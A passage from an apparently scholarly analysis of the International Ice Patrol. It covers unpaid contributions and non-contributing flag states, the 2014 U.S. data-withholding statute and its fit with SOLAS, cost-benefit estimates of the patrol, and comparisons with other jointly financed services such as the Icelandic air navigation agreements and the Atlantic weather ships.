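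#### Smaller debts

Yugoslavia stopped paying its bills, starting with the 1988 bill, and then broke up. By 1992 it owed about $287,000, and it was unclear which of the new states, if any, should pay.

Israel owed less. It made no payments for the seasons from 1983 to 1990, and the last six of those bills totaled $96,965. It paid for 1991, and by February 1995 it had agreed to settle the rest. A sum of that size would hardly have strained Israel's budget, so the bills were probably a low priority, and the United States seems to have done little to change that.

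Some apparent shortfalls are not real. Twelve governments appear to have paid only about 99 percent of their 1990 bills, probably because they paid the original amount before officials corrected a calculation error in the 1990 and 1991 bills. Only Britain had paid for 1992, but the bills had just gone out.

Armacost expected the United States to recover 90 to 95 percent of the cost in future. He based this on the 1989 bills, leaving out Liberia because it had withdrawn. He treated only Yugoslavia's bill and the unpaid part of Panama's as lost, a total of $108,000, or 7 percent of what the remaining foreign governments owed. But Canada, France, Israel and Poland had not paid for 1989 either. If none of them ever did, the unrecovered share would rise to 15 percent. The forecast also depended on no other large contributor withdrawing.

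### The right to withdraw

A contributing government may leave at any time without giving a reason. Under the older SOLAS text that the Nippon Foundation reproduces, a departing government's liability ended on 1 September if it gave notice at least six months before. The ice season ends on 1 July, so the government still owed its share for that year. The current rules have the same deadline for notice.

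According to the list of parties to the *Agreement Regarding Financial Support of the North Atlantic Ice Patrol*, Liberia gave notice of withdrawal on 13 February 1990, about two weeks before the deadline, and was out by September. Israel's notice was dated 14 April 1992, six weeks too late for that year, so it remained bound until September 1993. Armacost's 1995 count of nineteen contributors was out of date because Israel had already left.

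A government could withdraw without paying its debts. Liberia left owing four seasons' contributions, and the older text did not provide for interest or a penalty. In 1992 Liberian ships made up 14 percent of the traffic, more than those of any other country, and they received the same warnings as before. Had Liberia stayed, its bill for that year would have been about $689,000.

Liberia's formal withdrawal was worse for the other contributors than its failure to pay. The United States covered Liberia's unpaid bills while it was still a party, but after it left, the formula then in force divided its share among the remaining contributors.

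### Governments that never joined

Ships from 96 countries benefited from the patrol between 1987 and 1992, but no more than 20 governments had agreed to pay in any of those years. This comparison exaggerates the problem, since many of the 96 countries had hardly any ships in the area. Hungary, for example, had 3,416 gross register tons (GRT) of traffic in 1992, and its share of the cost would have been about $80, which might have been less than the cost of sending the bill.

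Tonnage gives a better idea of the scale. Thirteen countries accounted for 92 percent of all non-contributing tonnage in 1992, and these were the largest:

| Flag | 1988, million GRT | 1992, million GRT | Share of the 1992 cost, by tonnage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 24.9 | 20.1 | $461,800 |
| Bahamas | 6.6 | 9.6 | $219,300 |
| Cyprus | 9.3 | 9.5 | $217,600 |
| Malta | 1.2 | 5.8 | $133,300 |
| Singapore | 3.4 | 3.4 | $78,500 |

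The other eight were Russia, the Philippines, Turkey, Taiwan, India, Algeria, South Korea and Luxembourg.

Liberia, the Bahamas, Cyprus and Malta run open registries, which accept ships whose owners are based elsewhere. Ships registered in these four countries made up 31 percent of the traffic in 1992. Open registries compete for shipowners, partly on cost, so they have an extra reason to avoid a charge that rises with the size of their fleet. Panama also has an open registry, but it joined the contributing states in 1959.

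#### The extra cost to contributors

Armacost estimates that contributors were paying 154 to 180 percent of what they would have owed if the large non-contributors had joined. The lower figure includes twelve of these countries and leaves out Liberia. Adding the twelve would have increased the tonnage that shared the 1992 cost from 76.9 million to 118.9 million GRT, and adding Liberia as well would have brought it to 139.1 million. Norway's bill of $515,676 would have been about $333,000 without Liberia and $285,000 with it.

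These savings also depend on the new members paying. Liberia and Panama belonged to the agreement for decades and still ran up large debts. Under the 2002 formula, the United States bears the cost of serving ships from states that do not contribute, so the percentages no longer match what other contributors pay.

#### Were they obliged to pay?

The rules allowed these countries to join, and the older SOLAS text let governments outside the convention contribute on the same terms. But a government that joined would have received a bill for warnings its ships were already getting free.

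Whether SOLAS required them to contribute is less clear. The 1974 convention originally provided that "each Contracting Government specially interested undertakes to contribute" to the patrol's cost. "Undertakes" normally means a binding promise, and the Bahamas seems to have had an interest in the patrol, since its ships made up 6.6 percent of the traffic in 1992, more than Britain's.

Khan nevertheless concludes that there is effectively no legal obligation to contribute, only a certain pressure. Governments may stop paying at six months' notice, which supports his view, since a duty that a government can end at will is weak. Practice under the 1956 Agreement also supports it, because non-contributors were treated as governments to invite rather than as debtors. A government that has agreed to pay and then does not is in a different position, because it owes money for a specific season.

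Armacost suggested that the contributors discuss the problem at their review in 1995. None of the thirteen countries was on the Coast Guard's list of contributors for 2007.

### What is known about payments since 2002

The main public claim about payments under the current rules comes from the U.S. House Committee on Transportation & Infrastructure (2014). In *The Howard Coble Coast Guard & Maritime Transportation Act of 2014*, a guide to the bill of that name, the committee wrote that the countries concerned had failed to reimburse the United States "in over a decade". It put the cost of serving foreign ships at more than $40 million over five years, or about $8 million a year.

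The committee did not list the countries or say what bills they had received. If it meant that no foreign government had paid, then payments stopped at about the time the new rules came in. That would be surprising, because in 2002 the Finnish government told its parliament that it expected to keep paying, but less. A breakdown in American billing could explain this, but there is no direct evidence of one. The committee may instead have meant only the governments that did not pay, many of which had never agreed to pay.

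The $40 million does not measure unpaid bills either, because under the 2002 formula contributing governments owe only their own ships' share. In 1992 their ships made up about half of the foreign tonnage. If that was still true, they would have owed roughly $4 million a year, and the rest would have been the cost of serving ships whose governments owed nothing.

Khan suspected that some contributing governments had neglected their obligations, but could not establish whether they had. The United States must publish accounts, but the clauses Khan quotes do not require the accounts to show who has paid.

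### The American law of 2014

Congress responded in December 2014 by adding section 80304 to Title 46 of the U.S. Code. The section bars the Coast Guard from giving a ship data collected by the ice patrol unless the ship is registered in the United States or in a country that made its required payment for the previous year. It took effect on 1 January 2017, which gave governments two years to settle their accounts.

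The section applies "notwithstanding" the Coast Guard's other duties under the same chapter, including the duty to warn any ship known to be approaching a dangerous area. Read literally, it would bar the crew of a patrol aircraft from warning a Bahamian tanker heading for an iceberg. It has no exception for emergencies and does not allow waivers.

It is also difficult to apply as written. If the State Department still took two or three years to prepare its bills, even a government that paid promptly could not pay for 2016 in time for its ships to receive data in 2017. A country that has never agreed to contribute has no required payment, though Congress clearly meant to exclude its ships.

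#### Does it conflict with SOLAS?

Khan argues that the convention bars the United States from withholding the patrol's warnings from ships of states that do not pay. He concedes that Regulation 6 does not expressly forbid this, but thinks the convention's purpose and history do. The convention concerns safety of life at sea, and the patrol had offered its warnings to every ship since 1913. He adds that ships must now use the patrol's services when they cross the region in the ice season, which a captain could not do if the United States withheld the information.

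Khan argues that the United States' right to end the service for everyone does not include a right to discriminate by ending it only for some ships.

The wording of Regulation 6 supports his argument more than he acknowledges. The requirement that the patrol guard the ice limits to inform "passing ships" does not mention payment. If the United States wants to stop the patrol, it must notify every contracting government whose ships benefit, whether or not that government contributes. The cost formula also counts the tonnage of all ships, so the governments that adopted it expected non-contributors' ships to keep using the service.

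In US law, a later statute overrides an earlier treaty, so a conflict with SOLAS would not by itself make section 80304 invalid. But under a principle from an 1804 Supreme Court case, American courts avoid reading a statute as a breach of international law if another reading is possible. Under such a reading, the Coast Guard could treat a general broadcast as information for the public and apply the ban only to data it sends to a particular ship. The same 2014 act also supports a narrow reading, because it extended the duty to warn approaching ships, which had applied to patrol vessels, to the whole patrol. Congress would have had little reason to extend that duty if it meant to abolish it for most of the world's ships.

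#### The case for the law

SOLAS gives the United States almost no way to make governments pay beyond sending another diplomatic note. The United States cannot charge interest or reduce a debtor's service. When Liberia stopped paying, its ships lost no service. If service depended on payment, owners and insurers would have a reason to press their flag states to contribute, and an open registry that refused might lose ships to a competitor.

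Access would also be inexpensive. At 1992 costs, Malta could have covered its entire fleet for about $133,000 under the later formula. Each government would pay only for its own ships, so none would have grounds to object that it was paying for other countries' ships.

The main objection is that the penalty would endanger crews for a decision made by finance ministries. A collision could also draw American and Canadian rescuers into a dangerous operation far offshore and spill oil on the fishing grounds of the Grand Banks. The United States would save little money, because the patrol has to find the same icebergs however many ships it warns. The law makes most sense as a threat that persuades governments to pay before the penalty has to be imposed.

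#### The trouble with restricting a broadcast

The threat works only if governments believe the Coast Guard could carry it out. The patrol sends its warnings by open broadcast and posts them on public websites, so ships of any flag can receive them. The Coast Guard could encrypt the broadcasts, but it would have to supply keys to thousands of ships and change them whenever a ship changed flag or its government fell behind on payments. A fault in the system could leave a paying country's ship without a warning.

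Other countries would also have to cooperate. Canada and Germany broadcast the ice chart by radiofax, and the Canadian Ice Service, which the American law does not bind, helps produce the daily analysis. Shipping companies could download the iceberg limit ashore and forward it to their ships. SOLAS requires a captain who meets dangerous ice to tell ships nearby, and makes no exception for ships whose governments have not paid.

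There is no public sign that the Coast Guard has tried to restrict its general warnings. In 2023, six years after the law took effect, the patrol was still advertising its open broadcasts and websites. The official text of section 80304 was unchanged as of March 2026, so Congress had not repealed the restriction or added a waiver. The Coast Guard may have adopted the narrow reading of the law, or it may not have applied the law at all.

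It would be easier to withhold services that the patrol provides to individual ships, such as special charts for crews working inside the iceberg limit. But most merchant ships stay outside the limit and never ask for these charts, so the threat would have little effect. The patrol also does not seem to reserve the charts for contributors. A Portuguese submarine received some in 2024, though Portugal was not on the 2007 list of contributing governments. But Congress may not have had warships in mind, and Portugal could have begun contributing since 2007.

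## Whether the patrol prevents collisions and is worth its cost

A threat to withhold iceberg warnings works only if ships are better off with them. The patrol has a good safety record, which the U.S. Coast Guard (2005) has called "impeccable". But the record is weak evidence of how many collisions the patrol has prevented, because collisions with icebergs are so rare and ships have changed so much since 1912. The evidence that the warnings save ships time is better.

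### The safety record

Pritchett wrote in the 1990s that nobody had reported a collision between a ship and an iceberg outside the published limit since the patrol began. The claim does not cover ships that went inside the limit, or the years during the two world wars when the patrol stopped. It is also hard to apply to the early decades, when a cutter mainly followed the southernmost ice and broadcast its position.

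The record also covers only reported collisions. A crew that hit a growler at night might not know what had dented the hull, and an owner might repair the damage without telling the Coast Guard. A sinking on a busy route would be much harder to miss, so the record is more convincing for lost ships than for damaged ones.

Ships still hit icebergs inside the limit, which some have to cross to reach Canadian ports. Pritchett counts three such collisions in 1993. All three caused significant damage, but nobody died. He points out that the owners may have lost more revenue during the repairs than they spent on them.

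Pritchett worked for the Coast Guard and does not explain how it collected collision reports or whether it compared them with other records. An independent check would start by finding collisions in insurance claims and accident investigations, then compare each one's position with the iceberg limit in force that day.

In 1994 the Coast Guard tried to find out what the patrol meant to insurers. An official at Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, canvassed about twenty affiliated organisations and found nobody who used or monitored the patrol's warnings (Armacost, 1995, *Cost and Operational Effectiveness Analysis for Selected International Ice Patrol Mission Alternatives*). This suggests that Lloyd's had no estimate of how far the patrol reduced its losses. It doesn't show that the warnings were useless, because insurers may have left the matter to captains, since policies could require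 ships to monitor all warnings.

### Losses before the patrol

The usual baseline is 1882 to 1890, when ice sank 14 ships and seriously damaged 40 around the Grand Banks, according to the U.S. Coast Guard. That is about three sinkings every two years. The true number was higher because the count excludes the many whaling and fishing vessels that hit ice.

Khan gives the same figures as a minimum for commercial and passenger ships. Neither he nor the Coast Guard says who made the count or why it stops in 1890. Records of early accidents can also differ widely. The Coast Guard reports that 70 people died when the Lady of the Lake sank off Newfoundland in 1833, while Khan reports about 265 deaths.

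A bigger problem is that the count ended more than twenty years before the first patrol. During that time the main steamship companies adopted fixed lanes, and steamers replaced many of the remaining sailing ships. If losses had already fallen by 1912, the patrol did not cause that part of the decline. A fair comparison would need the number of losses in the last years before the patrol and the number of crossings in both periods.

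### Other reasons for the decline

Some changes since 1912 made collisions less deadly without making them less likely. The Titanic's lifeboats had room for 1,176 people, but more than 2,200 were on board. Enough lifeboats would have saved many more people. Airliners later took over most transatlantic passenger travel, so a ship near the Grand Banks is now more likely to carry cargo and a small crew than a thousand passengers. Stronger hulls and better watertight compartments also make a damaged ship more likely to stay afloat.

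Other changes made collisions less likely. Radar has blind spots, but it shows crews many icebergs that a lookout would miss. Captains also became more cautious. The Titanic's officers had received radio warnings of ice from other ships, and Khan lists the ship's speed into the ice field among the main issues for the 1912 inquiries. Greater willingness to act on such warnings would have reduced the risk even without the patrol.

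Some of these improvements are hard to separate from the patrol itself. Satellite positioning shows only the ship's own position, so it helps most when the captain also has a reliable iceberg limit to steer around. Commercial routing advice also depends on the patrol. In 1994 Oceanroutes, a company that recommended routes to ships, was passing ice information from the patrol's bulletins to between 1,200 and 1,500 ships a year in the North Atlantic. If better routing prevented collisions, the patrol deserves part of the credit.

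### Years and waters without a patrol

Ships crossed the Atlantic without an ice patrol during the war years, but conditions were so unusual that those years are a poor test of the patrol's effect. Convoys changed course to avoid submarines, ships sailed without lights, and investigators often had trouble establishing why a ship had disappeared.

There were also too few such years to reveal a moderate effect. If losses occur independently at a steady average rate, the chance of seeing none is e^(−rate × years). If ending the patrol led to one extra loss every thirty years, the chance of seeing no extra loss in six seasons without it would be e^(−6/30), or 82 percent, so seeing none would be only weak evidence against an effect of that size. If losses had returned to the rate of the 1880s, however, six seasons would almost certainly have included several, so the war years could show whether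 the patrol alone was preventing frequent disasters.

Another comparison comes from waters outside the patrol's area, where the Danish ship Hans Hedtoft struck an iceberg near the southern tip of Greenland in January 1959 and sank with all 95 people on board. It was on the return leg of its maiden voyage, so an iceberg could still sink a new ship well after radar had come into use. But a patrol might not have saved it, because it was sailing from Greenland in midwinter and could not have avoided icy waters by taking a more southerly route, as a liner bound for New York could.

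The 1993 collisions provide a closer comparison, because ships inside and outside the limit that year had access to similar radar and navigation equipment. There were three reported collisions inside the limit and none outside, so modern equipment had evidently not removed the danger for ships among icebergs. Because there was far more ice inside the limit, the difference does not measure the patrol's effect. But it supports the patrol's basic advice to keep away from the ice instead of relying on radar to get through it.

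#### Do captains change course?

The patrol can prevent a collision only if a captain acts on a warning. In May 1993 the patrol sent a questionnaire to 202 shipping companies whose ships had reported ice the year before. Only 26 had replied by November. Of these, 84 percent said they always used the patrol's products, and half said they altered course because of ice warnings.

The companies that replied were probably more interested in icebergs than most, since their ships had already reported some. Even so, half did not say that they changed course. Some of their ships may already have been on routes clear of the ice.

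Researchers could now test this by using AIS signals to compare ships' tracks before and after the patrol moves the limit. They could then estimate how many icebergs lay in the water the ships avoided. Thousands of crossings would provide much more evidence than a handful of collisions, but researchers would still have to estimate what captains would have done without the warning.

### The 1995 effectiveness study

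The Coast Guard commissioned Armacost's study to find better or cheaper ways of running the patrol. He took the patrol's existing performance as the standard and compared the cost of different ways to achieve it. He did not test whether the patrol prevented collisions.

He had little choice, because the Coast Guard had no good measure of the patrol's success. It called its official measure a "casualty rate" but calculated it as a safety rate. Collisions were so rare that this rate would stay close to perfect whether or not the patrol worked well. In its own description of the program, the Coast Guard admitted that the measure was weak, and it did not specify which area the rate covered.

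A 1994 workshop had proposed eight other measures, including the difference between the published limit and the true one, the number of icebergs reported outside the limit, and the number of calls for the ice chart. Armacost thought the number of icebergs outside the limit came closest to measuring what mattered, but there were so few that managers could not learn much from the count. He left the choice of a measure to a wider review of the patrol.

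The study considered many ways to search for ice. Armacost concluded that no existing or planned satellite could replace aircraft. He also rejected drones, which then cost $10 million or more per system. The study also considered a shore radar at Cape Race, but Canadian officials had compared its reports with the results of patrol flights in 1992 and found little correlation. The study still had to address who should manage the patrol and fly the aircraft.

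| Annual cost in 1995 dollars | Management | Search flights |
|---|---|---|
| US Coast Guard | $1,176,000 | $3,393,222 |
| Canada's ice service | $859,000 | $1,865,000 |
| US National Ice Center, using Canadian aircraft | $747,000 | $900,000 |

The comparison with the Canadian proposal unfairly makes the Coast Guard look expensive. The Coast Guard's figures include a 30 percent charge for overheads and assume 600 flight hours a year. The Canadian proposal assumed 420 hours, and its detection rate was uncertain.

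The National Ice Center's figure is even more doubtful. The center assumed that Canada would supply an aircraft for $1,500 an hour, but Armacost calculated a cost of $4,186 an hour from Canada's proposal. At that rate, the center's 613 hours of flying would cost about $2.6 million, and most of the apparent saving would disappear.

Armacost did not recommend an immediate change of management. He called the patrol "well managed" and advised the Coast Guard to ask Canada for more detail about its search method. He considered a digital upgrade to the Coast Guard's radar essential if it kept flying. The upgrade would cost about $2.1 million, which he expected shorter searches to recover in four and a half years. He also wanted a new computer system and a fuller study of what ships needed.

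#### What abolition would save

The study also estimated how much the Coast Guard would save by ending the patrol. In a year of heavy ice, the full cost was $4,569,222, but the immediate saving would be only $477,500, on items such as travel and drifting buoys. The saving would rise to about $3.4 million if the Coast Guard also dismissed the patrol's sixteen staff and gave up the aircraft capacity they used. The remaining $1.2 million was overhead and aircraft depreciation, which other programs would have to absorb.

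The smallest figure understates the patrol's cost because, without the patrol, the Coast Guard could use the people and aircraft it kept for other valuable work. The Coast Guard's bills to other governments also understated the cost. Armacost found that the patrol cost $657,034 more in 1994 than the Coast Guard reported to the State Department.

### The value of shorter routes

Pritchett had too few collisions to estimate their probability, so he calculated what the patrol saves cautious captains, who without its warnings would detour around the farthest limit the ice had reached in the past. He assumed that this detour averaged 186 nautical miles, which takes 9.3 hours at 20 knots. A typical American container ship cost about $1,000 an hour to run, including fuel, wages, maintenance and the cost of the ship itself, so the patrol was worth $9,300 per voyage. Pritchett multiplied this by 382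 American voyages a season to get about $3.55 million. The American share of the patrol's cost in 1994 was $646,821, so the patrol returned $5.49 for every dollar spent.

The result is less precise than it looks. Pritchett made up the distribution of distances for his example and treated all American traffic as container ships. He also estimated the number of voyages by dividing gross tonnage by the weight of cargo one ship could carry, so the units do not match.

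The return also depends on the cost formula used at the time. If the formula had counted all ships, as it has since 2002, the United States would have paid about $2.29 million of the 1994 cost, and the return would have been about 1.55. Pritchett argued that the patrol would still be worthwhile if its value were half his estimate, but under the later formula, halving the value would bring the return to American shipping below one. These returns exclude what American importers and exporters gain when foreign ships carry their goods by a shorter route.

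Oceanroutes gave a lower estimate in a 1994 letter to Pritchett. Without the patrol, Oceanroutes would have had to rely on past ice limits and chance reports from ships, and recommend more cautious routes. It expected this to cost its clients about $2,500 per voyage, or $3 million to $4 million a year.

This estimate is probably more realistic than Pritchett's, because the company's business was choosing routes and it did not assume that every ship would avoid the worst limit on record. However, the letter doesn't show how the company reached the figure, and the company was a satisfied user of the bulletins. Even so, the estimated savings to this one company's clients roughly equaled the $3.6 million that the Coast Guard reported as the patrol's cost that year.

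Delays can also be expensive for people ashore. The U.S. Coast Guard estimated in 2005 that a ship arriving 24 hours late could cost upwards of $100,000, including the effects on railways, trucking companies, mills and shops. That is more than $4,000 an hour, over four times Pritchett's rate. But a delay of two or three hours may cause no disruption, so applying the higher rate to every short detour would be misleading.

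### The break-even point

The patrol cost an average of 2.3 cents a ton on Armacost's 1992 figures, or $1,150 for each passage by a 50,000-ton ship. If each such passage saved the $2,500 that Oceanroutes estimated, the patrol would be worth more than twice its cost without preventing any collisions. It would break even if just under half of the passages saved that much.

These savings depend on what captains would do without the patrol. The patrol saves time for cautious captains, who would otherwise detour around the ice, and lowers the risk for bolder ones, who would not. An estimate that credits the patrol with both the full detour avoided and the full reduction in risk on the same voyage counts the benefit twice.

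If the patrol saved no time, it would have to pay for itself by preventing losses. The break-even reduction in the chance of a loss on each passage would be the patrol's cost per passage divided by the cost of a loss. The table uses the patrol's 1992 cost of $3.3 million and three invented values for the cost of losing a ship, including cargo, lives and pollution.

| Cost of one loss | Reduction needed per 50,000-ton passage | Losses the patrol must prevent |
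|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 1 in 17,000 | one every 6 years |
| $100 million | 1 in 87,000 | one every 30 years |
| $500 million | 1 in 436,000 | one every 150 years |

One loss every thirty years is about 2 percent of the rate between 1882 and 1890. On the middle estimate, the patrol could therefore cover its cost even if radar, better ships and other changes caused nearly all of the decline since then.

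The patrol must prevent more losses to be worth its cost if captains would otherwise sail straight through the ice region, because the detours it causes then add to that cost. The largest detour that Pritchett gives, 340 nautical miles, would add $17,000 at his hourly rate. To justify that, the patrol would have to reduce the chance of a $100 million loss by about 1 in 5,500 per passage. If every ship made such a long detour, the patrol would have to prevent a loss about every two years, or roughly a third of the rate in the 1880s. Most detours are shorter, and few captains would ignore the ice completely, so the patrol probably needs to prevent far fewer losses than that.

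The patrol has also become more expensive. In 2014 a House committee put the cost of serving foreign ships alone at about $8 million a year. If the patrol saved ships no time, it would have to prevent a $100 million loss about every twelve years to justify that cost. If each life is worth $10 million, preventing a disaster on the scale of the Titanic, with 1,500 deaths, would justify the same cost even if such a disaster would otherwise happen only about once in 1,900 years.

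Armacost and Pet-Edwards describe risk in terms of what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. For the patrol, the likelihood is the hardest part to estimate. The break-even figures show only how high it would have to be to justify the patrol's cost, not that the patrol prevents one loss in thirty years.

The patrol as a whole can be worth its cost even if some flights are not. In the 1995 study, searching by air cost about $5,100 an hour including overheads, so a nine-hour flight cost about $46,000. If the crew found clear water and the patrol pulled back the iceberg limit, nineteen ships would each have to save $2,500 to cover that cost.

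## Other monitoring and safety services that states finance jointly

The patrol is probably worth more than it costs, but that doesn't explain why it has lasted, because governments often fail to pay for useful services. It may have lasted because it is cheap, because the United States is willing to run it, because officials can count the ships that use it, or because the icebergs keep coming back. Other jointly financed services have only some of these features, so comparing them with the patrol offers a rough test of which ones matter.

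### Air navigation in Iceland and Greenland

Many flights between Europe and North America pass through airspace managed by Iceland or, around Greenland, by Denmark. The two countries provide air traffic control, communications and weather observations on a scale that their own traffic would not justify. Other states help pay for these services under two 1956 agreements administered by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations aviation agency. ICAO's *Danish/Icelandic Agreements* reports 25 parties, including the two providers.

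Governments originally paid nearly the whole cost of the services covered by the Danish and Icelandic joint financing agreements. The Canadian transport ministry's review, *Contribution Program for the Danish and Icelandic Joint Financing Agreements* (2005), reports that Denmark and Iceland each bore 5 percent of their own costs and the parties together covered the rest. In 1974 the parties began to shift the cost to airlines. By 2005, according to the review, airlines paid 90 percent of what Denmark and Iceland did not. The airlines' true share was probably higher, since the review also reports that governments paid for little more than a tenth of the weather services.

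#### The charge on each crossing

The current rules, in ICAO's *Agreement on the Joint Financing of Certain Air Navigation Services in Iceland* (2010), charge airlines separately for air traffic control, communications and weather services. The air traffic control charge depends on the distance flown through the Icelandic and Greenland airspace. An aircraft that crosses 1,500 kilometres of it pays 15 times the rate for 100 kilometres. The other two charges are flat fees per crossing. A flight that passes south of the Icelandic airspace can therefore be charged for weather services but not for air traffic control.

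Iceland's flat charges for a full crossing totalled 5,282 kronur (roughly $40) in 2024, according to *International Route Air Navigation Services* (2024). A British company, NATS, collects the charges for Iceland and Denmark, and airlines must pay in pounds, according to NATS's *Denmark/Iceland Charge Rates*.

ICAO's governing council sets each charge by dividing the expected cost of the service by the expected number of crossings. If airlines pay less than planned, the council adds the shortfall to the amount it recovers two years later. For example, if a service costs $10 million a year and ICAO expects 100,000 crossings, it charges $100 per crossing. If only 60,000 flights cross, the charges raise $4 million too little. Two years later they have to raise $14 million, which is $140 per crossing if traffic has returned to 100,000 and $233 if it is still 60,000.

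Airlines therefore pay more per flight after a slump, when they can least afford it. In November 2022 their trade association, IATA, demanded that the Danish and Icelandic providers reverse planned fee increases averaging 30 percent, according to AIN's *IATA Slams 30% Increase in North Atlantic Airspace Fees* (2022). Shortfalls from the pandemic may explain part of the increase.

#### What governments still pay

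Governments pay for the part of the service that ICAO does not attribute to aviation. Each government's share depends on how often its civil aircraft cross the ocean. A flight from London to New York counts as one crossing, a flight from Iceland to New York as two-thirds, and a flight from Iceland to London as one-third. The agreement for Greenland also divides costs by crossings.

Charging airlines for the service requires deciding how much of it benefits aviation. Until 1999, airlines paid 60 percent of the cost of weather observations. They argued that modern aircraft no longer needed surface and balloon readings, but forecasters showed that the computer models behind aviation forecasts used both. An ICAO study group thought it could justify charging airlines the full cost, but settled on 90 percent because nobody could measure how much other users benefited.

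ICAO also gives the paying governments more control than the ice patrol's contributors have. Iceland must submit its cost estimates by 15 September each year, and ICAO audits Iceland's spending. ICAO's council approves the estimates and the final accounts, and governments without a seat may join the discussion of the estimates. ICAO may also inspect the services.

The payment record is harder to judge. By 2003, Canada was about $271,000 in credit and expected to owe nothing until 2010, but this resulted from a rule change and shows little about other governments' payments. Until 2001, governments covered the payments that airlines missed. Since then, missed payments have been added to later charges, so other airlines pay them. ICAO only has to pass on the money it receives, so if a government defaults, Iceland may bear the loss, as the United States does with the ice patrol.

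A government can leave the agreement with a year's notice. Australia gave notice in December 1975 and left at the end of 1976, according to the entry for the *Agreement on the joint financing of certain Air Navigation Services in Iceland* in Verdragenbank, a Dutch treaty database. Under the present rules, a government would save little by leaving because its airlines would still owe the charges.

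### Charging the user or the state

In 2005 Indian and Austrian airlines paid the same charges as everyone else, although neither country was a party to the agreements. A user charge like this removes most of the free-rider problem that the ice patrol faces, without denying anyone the service. It also removes the advantage that open registries get from staying out of the agreements.

Charges are easier to collect from aircraft than from ships. Air traffic controllers know which aircraft are crossing, but a ship can use an iceberg bulletin without telling anyone. Still, customs officials already record the voyages that count towards the patrol's bill, so a port could add the patrol's charge to its other fees. At 1992 costs, the charge per passage for a 50,000-ton ship would have been about the cost of running a container ship for an hour.

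To introduce such a charge, the parties to SOLAS would have to amend the 2002 rules, which make governments the payers, or the United States and Canada would have to impose it themselves. Shipowners whose flag states do not contribute would have good reason to object.

Billing ships would also cost more than billing governments. The State Department can bill some sixteen foreign governments with a few diplomatic notes, whereas a user charge would mean sending thousands of invoices, some of which would go unpaid. Airlines' charges also have to cover the cost of collection and ICAO's administrative expenses. These overheads are easier to justify when the total bill is large, and the Danish and Icelandic services cost an estimated $29.2 million in 2004, several times as much as the ice patrol in the 1990s.

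Governments still have a role when users pay charges. ICAO officials told Transport Canada that they would ask the parties for temporary funding if traffic collapsed. Transport Canada also thought charges would probably rise if ICAO stopped checking the costs. It found the charges reasonable, since a full crossing in 2004 cost nearly 130 Canadian dollars, compared with about 150 for similar services from Canada's own provider. But it warned that such comparisons are rough, and it struggled to find data linking the services to flight safety. As with the ice patrol, governments have kept paying without a good measure of how many accidents the service prevents.

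### The Atlantic weather ships

During the Second World War, ships stationed across the North Atlantic sent weather reports to forecasters and aircraft. There were 17 to 21 of these stations in 1945 but only one by May 1946, according to *Joint Support Arrangements for Air Navigation Facilities in International Civil Aviation* (Pandya, 1961). Airlines were beginning to cross the Atlantic in large numbers, and no country was responsible for the middle of the ocean. Governments agreed to run 13 stations at a conference in London in September 1946.

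The ships also relayed radio messages and rescued people. ICAO's *The North Atlantic Ocean Stations Agreement* recounts that in October 1947 the US Coast Guard cutter Bibb, while at one of the stations, saved everyone aboard a flying boat that had run low on fuel and come down in ten-metre seas.

Like the 1914 convention on safety at sea, the 1946 agreement never formally entered into force. Every signatory had to accept it, and Belgium's parliament did not ratify it. The governments carried it out anyway, and the whole network was running by June 1949. Later agreements needed acceptance only from the countries that operated most of the ships, so one small contributor could no longer keep them from taking effect.

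#### Ships or money

Under the *Agreement on North Atlantic Ocean Stations* (1954), a government could contribute a ship or pay cash. Belgium, Denmark, Israel, Italy and Switzerland together owed £193,378 a year. All of it was to go to France, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom, which ran ships. The United States and Canada also ran ships but got none of this money. Governments could not charge airlines for the service unless all the parties agreed.

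By 1968 the parties based 80 percent of each country's share on how often its aircraft crossed the Atlantic and 20 percent on other benefits, such as better weather forecasts on land. The crossings gave them a yearly measure of use, much like tonnage for the ice patrol. But ships were harder to divide among governments than money, and the governments that ran the ships often contributed more than their calculated share.

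The United States was the first to complain, and in the summer of 1953 it decided to withdraw from the weather ship network. Pandya points out that it could then have run its own network and charged foreign airlines whatever it liked. At a conference in Paris the next February, other governments argued that a smaller network would be enough and acknowledged that Western Europe also gained from the weather reports. The United States stayed and agreed to operate ten of the 21 ships, which was still more than its share.

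In 1959 the Netherlands complained that rising costs had left the European operators, especially itself, with too much of the burden. A conference in 1960 adjusted the European payments for differences in the cost of running ships. It also set up a common fund, partly to recognise the extra work of the United States and Canada. The parties could settle such disputes because the agreement let any of them request a conference, a right that the ice patrol's present rules do not give.

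ICAO put the cost of the weather ships in 1964 at $84 for each crossing that benefited, which implies a total of about $4.7 million. That is more than the ice patrol reported spending in 1992, even before allowing for inflation.

#### Governments that did not join or pay

If a government failed to pay or to supply a ship, ICAO's council had to consult the other governments and call a conference if they could not agree on what to do. The 1954 agreement set no penalty, and ships continued to serve every aircraft.

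Some governments that at first refused to pay later agreed to. After 1946, ICAO tried without success to persuade Switzerland to join, but by 1954 Switzerland had agreed to pay £45,807 a year. ICAO reports that sixteen countries were making regular cash contributions in 1968. Another seven ran ships, bringing the total to 23 contributors. Only 18 countries were parties, so at least five were contributing without having joined. ICAO does not say how much money was overdue.

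#### How the need ended

Jet airliners cruised above most of the weather and relied less and less on the ships for anything but data, but meteorologists valued the observations more as their science advanced. In 1972 the governments decided to end ICAO's scheme in June 1975. The World Meteorological Organization, the UN agency for weather, took over a smaller network under a new treaty, the *Agreement for Joint Financing of North Atlantic Ocean Stations* (Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs, 2007).

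Satellites, drifting buoys and automatic reports from airliners gradually replaced the remaining ships. ICAO says the last ship's service ended in 1986, though it also describes talks in 1984 about keeping some ships until 1988.

The weather-ship agreement listed the stations and the number of ships for each, and it lost its purpose when forecasters found cheaper ways to observe the weather. It might have lasted longer if the states had promised weather observations by any suitable means. The ice patrol survived similar changes in technology, perhaps partly because Regulation 6 leaves the method of searching open.

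### Monitoring air pollution in Europe

Governments cannot divide the cost of monitoring air pollution by counting ships or flights. Sulphur from one country's power stations can fall as acid rain in several others, and every government can use the measurements that trace it. In Europe, a programme called EMEP collects and analyses this information under a 1979 convention on cross-border air pollution. When governments negotiated its finances, EMEP worked through three international centres, one for chemistry and two for meteorology.

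At first EMEP depended on voluntary contributions and money from the UN Environment Programme. According to the United Nations' *Protocol to the 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution* (1988), these sources together were too small to support the full work plan, and the Programme's funding would stop at the end of 1984. In September 1984, governments agreed to make contributions mandatory for parties within the monitored area.

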